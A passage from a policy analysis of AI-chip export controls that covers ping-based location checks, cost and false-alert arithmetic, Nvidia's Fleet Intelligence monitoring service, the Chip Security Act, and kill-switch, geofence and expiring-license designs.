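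A proxy can make a chip in Shenzhen appear to have a Malaysian IP address, but it slows the reply to a delay check because the signal still has to go to Shenzhen and back. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners can route location pings through proxy networks or disable them with "relative ease". The proxy objection is a good one against address lookup, but not against a timed, signed reply from a chip whose key is secure. The objection about disabling pings is harder to answer, because no landmark can force a chip to reply.

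Hoefer also argues that a server's location means little unless officials know whose workloads it runs, and supporters of delay checks partly agree. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip", though he meant this to reassure people about privacy.

### The H100 prototype

Developers have tried a delay check on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports a successful demonstration, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, cites working prototypes as proof that the technology is feasible. Avellar and Grunewald, however, call the prototype "rudimentary" and give no figures for its accuracy or the number of chips involved.

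The prototype is good evidence that the basic exchange works on an existing chip without new hardware. A global system would also have to cope with thousands of data centers, unreliable networks and owners who want to cheat, so the prototype is weak evidence that one would work. H100s already in use may need a firmware update before they could take part, because they support attestation only in confidential-computing mode. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

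### Compromised checks and silent chips

A false "near" result can occur only if one of the method's assumptions fails. If someone has copied the chip's key, a decoy near the landmark can sign the replies. If someone controls the landmark, its times can't be trusted. Manipulating the network path is less effective against the vacuum bound, because it can only add delay or bring the delay closer to the physical minimum. But it can still mislead a calibrated system, especially if the chip is close to its claimed location. IAPS therefore expects delay checks to deter companies that fear being caught, but not to stop a government that is willing to spend heavily and doesn't mind being discovered.

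A registry of each chip's expected location would make cheating harder. Without one, an owner only has to make a chip seem to be somewhere outside China. If BIS knew which city a chip was supposed to be in, it could place landmarks nearby and check whether the timing of the chip's replies fit that city. To cheat, an owner would then need chips registered reasonably close to where they were secretly running, or much more elaborate control of the delays.

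The simplest way for a smuggler to avoid the check is to run a cluster on a closed network with no route to any landmark. The chips could not respond to the check but would train models as well as before. Chips that are being shipped, stored or repaired would not respond either. Even a working chip in an approved data center may not respond at first, because firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside. The IAPS plan would have owners configure their networks to let the checks through, and report when they resell a chip or take it out of service.

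Those reports would account for many of the chips that don't respond, but a diverter could file a false one. If an owner reports that 200 chips are in a warehouse, BIS can't use the landmarks to tell whether they are there or on a closed network in Shenzhen. It would have to send an inspector or ask the owner to return a few of them.

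## How much diversion the checks would catch, and at what cost

BIS can't send an inspector after every chip that stops replying, so it matters how many diverted chips each method finds for the money. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) and a companion piece on cost, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found ping-based location verification more cost-effective than physical inspection. The cost comparison comes from a simulation, not a field trial. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of inspections.

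### Which methods met CSET's criteria

Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. On a plain reading, this means that a regulator can check the result, the result is right, a dishonest owner cannot easily fake it, and the regulator can repeat the check. The researchers applied these criteria to five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, ping checks and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

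Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The table compares these results with the effectiveness ratings in another 2026 assessment.

| Method | Met all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High (random return requests) |
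| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
| GPS | No | Not rated |
| Topology-based geolocation | No | Not rated |
| Ping checks | Yes | High |

Most of the rejected methods are insecure because an owner can fake GPS signals, network addresses, videos and inventory records. The case against mail-in inspection is more debatable, since officials receive the chip itself. A smuggler might be able to bring one chip back from China in time to mail it in, but probably not fifty, so the two assessments may rest mainly on different assumptions about how many chips BIS would request.

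A method can meet the security criterion and still be cheated, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. A company with one small data center could then choose inspections, and a better video system might qualify later.

### How many alerts would be right

A ping check rarely proves that a chip is in China. More often, BIS would see that a chip had stopped replying, or that its replies had become too slow to rule out China, and would have to decide when to raise an alert. Any rule for raising alerts will miss some diverted chips and flag some honest owners.

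Suppose the system covers 1,000,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1 percent of them, or 10,000. If the system flags 80 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 990,000, it produces 8,000 true alerts and 4,950 false ones. About 62 percent of the alerts are then correct. Even with the low error rate, false alerts are numerous because undiverted chips outnumber diverted ones 99 to 1.

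If $d$ is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, $s$ the share of those that the system flags, and $f$ the share of honest chips that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{d\,s}{d\,s + (1-d)\,f}$$

None of the three inputs is known. For $d$, Epoch AI's median of roughly 3 percent and Nvidia's figure of less than 0.5 percent give a rough range, although neither measures $d$ for the chips in a future tracking system. Each row below changes one input from the starting example.

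| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| 3% of chips diverted | 24,000 | 4,850 | 83% |
| 0.5% diverted | 4,000 | 4,975 | 45% |
| 0.1% diverted | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| 20% of diverted chips flagged | 2,000 | 4,950 | 29% |
| 5% of honest chips flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |

The assumption that the system flags only 0.5 percent of undiverted chips is probably the most optimistic one. IAPS estimated that checks based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm a permitted location more than half the time. If BIS treated every such failure as an alert, it would get at least 495,000 false alerts, and fewer than 2 in 100 alerts would be correct. A workable rule would have to flag something rarer, such as a chip whose replies suddenly become much slower than those of its neighbors.

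Smugglers can keep diverted chips on a closed network, so BIS could flag 80 percent of those chips only if it treated a failure to respond as suspicious. But chips that haven't been diverted also stop responding, for instance when they are replaced. At the supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, owners of the 990,000 chips that weren't diverted would replace about 4,450 a year. If owners didn't report these replacements, they alone would account for nearly all of the false alerts in the example.

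The number of alerts also grows with the number of chips. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of GPUs are in service in approved countries (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). It isn't clear how many are controlled AI chips, but at the rates in the example, a system covering 20 million chips would produce 99,000 false alerts.

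BIS could investigate many alerts as a single case. Chips in the same building share a network connection, so a change of internet provider could trigger thousands of false alerts at once, and one phone call might explain them all. Diverted chips also tend to move together, in whole servers or racks. The investigators' workload therefore depends more on the number of sites and owners with alerts than on the number of chips.

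### From an alert to a case

An alert is stronger evidence of diversion when it comes from a group of chips in which diversion is more common. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips came from a group of 100,000 sold through high-risk resellers, and the other 2,000 came from the remaining 900,000. With the same error rates, about 93 percent of alerts in the high-risk group would be correct (6,400 true and 460 false), compared with 26 percent elsewhere (1,600 true and 4,490 false). BIS could reasonably send an inspector after an alert in the first group and start with an email in the second.

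BIS can combine an alert with other information it already has. Feldgoise lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' voluntary disclosures and the findings of overseas inspections. An alert and a competitor's tip about the same company deserve more attention together than either would alone.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Repeating the ping wouldn't help much with a chip that has a permanently slow connection, because the chip would probably fail again. BIS could instead ask for a live video or the chip itself. If this second check confirmed 90 percent of the true alerts and only 5 percent of the false ones, 7,200 true alerts and about 250 false ones would remain, so about 97 percent would be correct. BIS would then miss 2,800 diverted chips, made up of the 2,000 it never flagged and 800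 it flagged but dropped after the second check.

Even a correct alert doesn't prove that a particular person broke the law. The registered owner may have sold the chip to a buyer who lied about its destination, or the chip may be in China under a license that BIS failed to match to it. To prove a violation, investigators need contracts, payments and messages that show who moved the chip and what they knew. Avellar and Grunewald therefore describe their methods as ways to detect violations and want BIS to investigate before it takes enforcement action.

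### What a ping system would cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a delay-based system using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is less than a dollar per chip. Even if the system cost $20 million, that would be $20 per chip, about a thousandth of the $22,500 that Hao Global paid for each H100.

Hoefer's essay for Tech Policy Press suggests a far higher cost. He argues that useful location tracking would need "vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation, and intensive verification protocols". The two views differ partly because IAPS priced a system that measures distance, whereas Hoefer also counts the work of finding out who controls the cluster. The low estimate may well be right for the software but still be a small part of the total cost.

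Following up on alerts could easily cost more than producing them. If an analyst needed two hours to resolve each of the 12,950 alerts in the example, at $100 an hour, one round would cost about $2.6 million before any inspections. That is more than twice the IAPS estimate for the whole system over several years. Honest owners would also spend time answering questions about chips that had never left the building.

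### The simulation

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they modeled what ping checks and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario.

This is a strong result within the model, because the ranking didn't depend on one favorable set of assumptions. But the number of scenarios is little evidence that they are realistic. A model with seven inputs that can each take ten values has 10 million combinations, and if the true value of an important input is outside the range tested, testing more combinations within that range won't help.

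An example with invented numbers (not CSET's) shows which assumptions matter. If a ping system costs $1 million and flags 8,000 diverted chips, each detection costs $125. Now suppose an inspector visits a data center that should have 2,000 chips and finds 20 of them (1 percent) missing. To match $125 per chip, the visit could cost no more than $2,500, which would barely cover the flight and a few days' work. If the ping system cost $20 million, each detection would cost $2,500, so a visit could cost up to $50,000 and inspections would be competitive. The same would be true if the system still cost $1 million but flagged only 400 diverted chips, because most of the others had gone silent and BIS ignored the silence.

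The choice of site matters at least as much. If the same inspector visited a site where 1,000 chips were missing, the visit would be worth $125,000 even at $125 per chip. An inspector who picks sites at random will seldom find such a site, but one who follows up on ping alerts has a much better chance. This is a good reason to use the methods together. Feldgoise recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for follow-on enforcement.

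Counting detections per dollar also leaves out the quality of the evidence. A ping alert gives BIS reason to suspect a problem, whereas an inspector can photograph an empty rack, open a replica server and question the staff. Prosecutors would much rather have the inspector's evidence, but a chip detected either way counts the same.

### Deterrence

Checks can also reduce smuggling without catching anyone, by making it more expensive. Feldgoise expects location verification to force smugglers to spend money evading it, which could deter some of them, though he calls the size of the effect "unknowable". Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion costs them enough.

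A one-time cost would mostly drive out small smugglers and leave the business to large ones. If developing a way to fake replies cost $1 million, a smuggler with 480 chips would pay about $2,080 per chip, or 9 percent of what Hao Global paid. A smuggler with 50,000 chips would pay $20 per chip, which would hardly affect the profit. If every chip needed separate work, such as extracting its key in a laboratory, the cost would affect large smugglers too.

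Putting the chips on a closed network costs very little, but it can expose the company that bought them. Suppose a front company orders 1,000 chips a month for two years and sends them all to China. If nobody notices, it diverts 24,000 chips. If the seller stops deliveries after three months because the chips aren't responding to location checks, the front company diverts 3,000. BIS might never recover those, but it would have prevented the diversion of the other 21,000, at least until the smugglers set up another company. Feldgoise similarly describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

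Measuring the effect of the checks would be hard because nobody knows how much smuggling there is now. If checks cut Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by a third, the result would still be well inside Epoch's 90 percent interval. A cut of that size could matter a great deal, since Epoch compares its median to all the computing power the AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

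Smugglers and buyers would also react to the checks, making their effect harder to estimate. Buyers in China might pay higher prices, in which case the number of chips smuggled would barely fall. They might also switch to older chips that can't answer a ping, to Chinese chips, or to renting chips abroad. BIS could try to measure the effect by introducing checks in some countries before others, but smugglers would probably move to the countries without checks, which would make the checks look more effective than they were.

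A drop in alerts wouldn't show that the checks were deterring smugglers either, because alerts would also drop if smugglers got better at evasion. If checks deterred 90 percent of the diversion in the starting example, the share of diverted chips would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The system would produce 800 true alerts, and 86 percent of all alerts would be false. Each detection would cost ten times as much as before, so by CSET's measure of chips detected per dollar, a system that had prevented most smuggling would look like a poor investment.

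## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

The ping system in CSET's cost comparison exists only as a simulation. Data-center operators already use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia developed to keep GPUs running well and now also presents as a way to show where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. That same week, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

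### The agent and the signed report

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each GPU server. Nvidia's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, gives its expected load as less than 500 megabytes of memory and less than 1 percent of processor time. The service works in four steps:

1. The operator enrolls the server by giving the agent an access token.
2. The agent takes readings from the server and its GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
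3. Once a day, or on request, the service checks the attestation of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs.
4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory report.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects, including each GPU's serial number, the server's public and private IP addresses, its disks and operating system, and regular readings of clock speed, memory use and errors. Most of the stated reasons for collecting this data concern maintenance. Serial numbers, for example, help with warranty claims. The readings show how hard a chip is working but don't identify whose workload it is running.

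Nvidia's *Get inventory report* describes a report in which each server's entry can include its serial numbers, public internet address, attestation result, enrollment and removal dates, city, country and coordinates. The coordinates in Nvidia's sample have four decimal places, or about 11 meters of latitude, but the service almost certainly can't locate a server that precisely.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that operators have also been able to request a signed report since version 1.5. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that the download contains a spreadsheet and a signature covering the whole file and the time Nvidia's service generated it. Anyone with Nvidia's public key can check the signature using a free tool. If the check succeeds, Nvidia's service produced the file and nobody has changed it since. If an operator changed "Shenzhen" to "Kuala Lumpur" before giving the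 file to BIS, the check would fail. But it would still succeed if the service had recorded the wrong city to begin with.

A signed report can also be incomplete. The operator can filter the servers by date, location group or tag before downloading a report, so an auditor would need to check that it covers everything. Even an unfiltered report leaves out servers the operator never enrolled. To find those, BIS would have to compare the report with sales records or the kind of registry Avellar and Grunewald propose.

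Removing an enrolled server is harder to hide. The operator can disconnect the agent with a single command, but removed servers stay in the inventory report, along with the date they were removed. If 20 servers disappeared from a Malaysian site on the same day, BIS could ask where they went.

The operator sees Fleet Intelligence's results first, and Nvidia holds the data because it runs the service. Tenants can use the tool too. BIS gets involved at the audit stage, when the customer uses the tool to show which chips it has and where they are. In the ping system that CSET modeled, by contrast, a regulator could repeat the check itself.

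### How the service infers location

PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the service estimates a GPU's location from the delay in communication between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is reportedly about as accurate as looking up the location of an IP address. The agent also collects the server's public IP address, which could serve as a second source of location data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits.

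As with any delay check, a dishonest operator could fake the result unless Nvidia times a reply signed by the chip itself. If Nvidia times only its connection to the agent, a server in Malaysia could answer quickly and separately forward the daily signature request to a B200 in Shenzhen. The service would not catch this without a strict time limit on the signature.

H100s and H200s would be easier to fake, since the service doesn't ask them for signatures. An operator could probably alter the agent, whose code is public, to report the serial numbers of chips that had left the building. (Publishing the code still has a benefit, because customers can check what the agent sends to Nvidia.)

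These weaknesses hardly matter if the operator is honest. Such an operator can use the service to document its inventory cheaply, and BIS can check the resulting list with a few inspections.

### From optional tool to condition of business

Nvidia first presented the service in December 2025, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025). It was an optional tool for finding overheating or faulty chips, and Nvidia stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers could decline to use an optional tool. In May 2026, Nvidia made the service free and generally available, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

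The November announcement removes the choice for some customers. It came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer House committees' questions in private, and three days before his public Senate hearing. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it applies to "some" of them.

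Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery and apply the new US rules on remote access worldwide. It is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of products and customers. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Reuters noted that having these executives report to Huang could raise concerns about the concentration of power. Nvidia also has a plainer conflict of interest, because it earns its revenue from the customers it will be checking. Having the chief compliance officer also report to the board might help with both problems, as might a board committee on export controls that Nvidia created on 17 November.

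### How much the requirement covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia has said its own cloud runs hundreds of thousands.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison with the whole installed base. Epoch's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 monitored GPUs were B200s, each worth about two and a half H100s, they would make up only about 1 percent of that total:

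$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 2.5}{22{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.011$$

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The total includes other companies' chips, which makes Nvidia's coverage of its own chips look too low, but it leaves out everything installed in 2026, which makes that coverage look too high. The new requirement should raise the number of monitored GPUs, perhaps by a lot if large neoclouds comply.

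The requirement leaves out neoclouds based in the United States, as well as companies and universities anywhere that run chips for their own use. It also appears to leave out the large general-purpose cloud companies. Distributors and resellers don't operate data centers, so a tool installed on working servers gives BIS little information about them.

Several known diversion schemes would have fallen outside it. Hao Global told Lenovo that its chips were for a user in the United States. In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian buyer allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so it may not have counted as a neocloud. Megaspeed would have counted as one. If it had enrolled every GPU it bought, the 50,000 Nvidia had not catalogued would have appeared in the inventory with a reported location. If it had enrolled only the other 86,000, Nvidia would have had a list of missing serial numbers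 to ask about. Either way, the report would not have shown whether Alibaba's engineers were using the chips.

Infobae notes that the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing are unknown. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia could stop selling to a company that refuses; it has already put one company, Megaspeed, on its "no sell" list. This would be a serious threat to a neocloud waiting for its next order, but a weaker one to a neocloud that already has the chips it needs or can buy them from a reseller.

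### What the Act would require

Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Republican Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, S. 1705. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would require chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling.

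The original text comes closest to that description. In the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Department has 180 days after enactment to require that covered products have mechanisms for verifying their location. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft replacement for the bill's text, listed a wider range of acceptable methods:

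- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that it can account for all the chips and keeps them under continuous, secure control;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is also flexible. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), BIS could require on-site audits, legal attestations (formal statements by a company, not a chip's signature) or location trackers. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the December version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries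 such as China.

The law's effect therefore depends largely on the regulations the Commerce Department would write. Accepting only ping checks and physical inspections would match CSET's recommendation, while accepting ordinary inventory software would mean exporters could comply with a kind of tool that CSET rejected as insecure. Fleet Intelligence falls between the two because it can prove a Blackwell chip's identity but may not be able to prove its location to a skeptical auditor.

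Certification would be convenient for a US cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, because the company could vouch for its own chips. That may be reasonable for a large company with a lot to lose, but the evidence would still be the company's own statement. To limit this risk, the July draft required the Secretary to decide whether the company could "verifiably" certify its control of the chips.

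According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, the Act would apply to products in export classifications 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z and 4A003.z. It would also cover similar classifications that later replace these. Servers classified by their encryption features have a different number, so whether they are covered would depend on the final text and regulations.

The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* summarizes the bill as requiring the mechanism before a product is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Under that wording, an H100 already running in Malaysia would not need the mechanism until its owner sold the chip or moved it abroad. The law would therefore cover existing chips only slowly, and a smuggler who bought chips before it took effect could ignore the requirement.

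License holders would also have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. This could fill a gap in the current rules, because a seller that learns of a possible diversion months after a lawful sale may have little reason to report it, especially if doing so could embarrass the company or lose it a customer. The duty would be weak on its own, because a seller that never checks has nothing to report. Combined with a tracking requirement, it would give BIS some of the tracking results without BIS having to collect them. CBO adds that companies that make, sell or transfer these chips but don't need a license would have to provide information when BIS asks.

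PolicyRisk also describes a study of further safeguards, due within a year, which could lead to additional requirements. The Commerce Department would assess each mechanism's feasibility, reliability, tamper resistance and effect on performance, as well as the cost of circumventing it at scale. The cost estimate would help show whether a mechanism could deter large smugglers as well as small ones.

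### The attempt to pass it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on China linked the bill to its finding that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop an AI model. Supporters also pointed to the Super Micro charges, which prosecutors had announced earlier that month.

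The unanimous vote shows support from both parties, but it did not make the bill law. Its sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By November, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other measures, one on chip sales and one on chipmaking equipment. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said he would work to keep them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them.

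On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three, Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

The Chip Security Act's chances looked good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. But chip measures have failed at this stage before. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. That act would have given US buyers priority for AI chips. Nvidia's position was weaker in December 2026, when senators from both parties were questioning Huang about diversion.

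### Objections and replies

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Tracking is still largely untested, in that nobody has published a test of a large system against owners trying to cheat it. Infeasibility is harder to argue now that Nvidia requires some of its customers to use a tracking tool, and the H100 prototype had already shown that a ping check could work on an existing chip. If ping checks proved impractical for some chips, the Commerce Department could accept audits instead, provided the final text of the Act kept that option.

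Tracking could also create security holes. The agent runs with administrator rights on machines that may hold valuable models and data, so a flaw in it or in its updates could be serious. Nvidia replies that the agent only reads information and can't change a GPU's settings, and that anyone can inspect its code. By default, the agent accepts connections only from programs on the same server, but an operator can open it to outside monitoring tools. Doing so carelessly could repeat the mistake that let Lava count GPUs from across the internet. Nvidia's central database is another risk because anyone who stole it could learn which data centers have which chips. Audits and inspections would avoid the software risks, but inspectors would have to enter the building.

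The burden on honest companies is hard to estimate. CBO expects the private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as significant. But CBO's estimate covers only the duty of unlicensed companies to provide information. CBO doesn't count the tracking requirement as a mandate, because nobody is entitled to an export license, so the estimate leaves out the main cost in dispute, which is what exporters would spend on audits or software. Software like Fleet Intelligence, which is free and uses little computing power, would be a light burden, while frequent inspections would be a much heavier one, especially for a company with many small sites.

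CBO estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million through 2031. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress, which would leave little time to investigate alerts. At two hours per alert, investigating the 12,950 alerts from one round in the earlier example would take about 13 people a full year. The Act could work with a staff this small only if exporters did most of the checking or the system raised far fewer alerts.

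Foreign customers might also lose trust in US chips. A European or Malaysian neocloud would have to send a US company its serial numbers, network addresses and a continuous record of how busy its machines were, while a US competitor would not. Some customers might look for other suppliers, particularly if they feared that the US government would later demand more than location data. The Act could reduce this imbalance if it applied the same rule to every covered chip sent abroad, whoever operated it. Nvidia has also weakened this objection by imposing the requirement on foreign neoclouds before any law compelled it to, presumably because it judged losing trust a smaller risk than further scandals over diversion.

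Both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Companies that sell location checks or audits would gain customers from a mandate, so their support is weak evidence that the methods work. Nvidia would benefit if the Commerce Department accepted Fleet Intelligence, because it could then comply using software it already has and keep control of the data. An independent test in which researchers tried to make diverted chips pass each proposed check would be more informative than either side's assurances.

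## Detecting a diverted chip and disabling it

An H100 that fails a location check in Shenzhen can still train models as well as before. Detection only gives BIS information, while a disabling mechanism stops the chip or limits what it can do. Public debate often conflates the two. Some critics of the Chip Security Act say it would require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out in reply that software for ping-based location verification could not alter a chip's performance.

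### What can follow an alert

The company responsible for the chip may get the first chance to explain. A June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would let the Commerce Department require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The rule would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before the report is due. If the explanation is unconvincing, BIS, Nvidia and prosecutors can respond in several ways without disabling the chip.

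| Response | What it can still achieve once the chips are in China |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Identify the buyer, the route and other shipments |
| Inspection | Confirm that the chips are missing from the authorized site |
| Refusal of further sales | Stop the next delivery |
| Withdrawal of updates and repair | Make the chips harder to maintain |
| Entity List designation | Cut the named company off from other US suppliers |
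| Prosecution | Punish people whom US courts can reach |

Megaspeed has faced most of these. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the government asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed, which would include chips that reached it through distributors. The investigation began in 2024, but the government did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026. If 50,000 of its chips did go to China, they could have been working there the whole time.

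Refusing further sales is probably the most useful response, because a front company that has diverted one order is likely to place another. Refusing repairs would have much less effect. One US supercomputing center replaced 0.45 percent of its GPUs a year, and at that rate a buyer who could get no replacements would lose only about 2 percent of its chips in five years. Withdrawing software updates would inconvenience the buyer, but old drivers keep working and another customer could pass on new ones.

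Prosecution can take years. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues note in *5G CATS* (2026) that investigators in recent US cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records long after the chips had left. In one Los Angeles case, prosecutors filed charges in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. A conviction can remove an experienced smuggler and deter others, but it doesn't bring back the chips. Some defendants, such as Steven Chang in the Super Micro case, remain beyond the reach of prosecutors.

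### Remote kill switches

With a remote kill switch, someone at Nvidia or BIS would sign an "off" command and send it over a network, and the chip's firmware would check the signature and shut the chip down. The owner has to trust whoever can sign the command, and BIS has to trust that the owner hasn't altered the firmware.

A remote "off" command is the simplest design and the least useful against smuggling. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet, and in an unknown location. Smugglers already have a reason to use a closed network, since it lets them avoid location checks. The command would therefore mostly reach chips held by legitimate owners.

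How much harm a mistaken command does depends on whether the chip can be switched on again. PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that would time a chip's replies over power lines, would disable chips permanently. If a chip failed a location check, the mechanism would overwrite a key that the chip needs to start up.

### Geofences

A geofence automatically stops a chip from running outside an approved area. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that works out its own location and restricts its operation in a prohibited place. The owner must not be able to falsify the location, so the design depends on the same keys, landmarks or satellite signals as a location check.

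The designer also has to decide what the chip does when it can't confirm its location. If it keeps running, a smuggler can defeat the geofence by blocking the signal. If it stops, the geofence works even on a closed network, but it also shuts down legitimate data centers that are offline or have slow connections. A large share of legitimate data centers could be affected, since the strictest delay checks may often fail to confirm a permitted location.

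Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the GPU package. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. A verifier would send challenges through the cell and time the chip's replies. Because the signal wouldn't pass through the host server or the public internet, the delay would vary much less. In simulation, the verifier rejected every reply relayed over fiber from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, the chip had to be 2,000 km away before the verifier rejected every relayed reply.

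Even this system would reject about one honest reply in a thousand. If it checked a chip every hour, it would make 1,000 checks in six weeks. Assuming failures are independent, the probability that an honest chip fails at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A rule like that of PowerCATS would permanently disable nearly two-thirds of chips that had not been diverted within six weeks. Rajaraman and colleagues instead give a chip a short lease to operate each time it passes a location check. A chip that fails a check stops when its lease runs out and starts again after its next successful check. The verifier flags a chip for investigation only if it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks, which would happen to a chip that had not been diverted in about one in a million such periods.

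The lease is a clear improvement, but nobody has built the system. The simulation had one device per cell and left out parts of the design, including the comparison with the carrier's own records. The system also couldn't help with H100s that owners already have, since they contain no radio.

### Licenses that expire

With an expiring license, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. (The license here is a small digital file, not the export license that BIS grants.) Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips:

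1. When the chip starts up or has used its previous allowance, it looks for a license in its memory.
2. It checks that the license carries its own device number, that it hasn't used the license before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It records the license as used and adds the permitted number of clock cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works, and at zero it stops and looks for another license.

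Petrie's example license allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use them up in about a week.

This design works offline. The owner of a closed cluster could email the device numbers to the regulator, receive the licenses and carry them in on a storage drive. Disconnecting the chip doesn't help a smuggler, because the chip doesn't need to receive a signal to stop working.

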